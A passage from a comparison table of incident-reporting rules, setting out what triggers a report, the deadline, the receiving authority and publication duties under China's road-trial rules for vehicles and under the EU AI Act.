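| China's road trial rules | Crash with death, serious injury or a wrecked vehicle | 24 hours | Provincial and city authorities | No general duty to publish |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, but not for vehicle safety components | Generally 15 days | Market surveillance authority | No general duty to publish |
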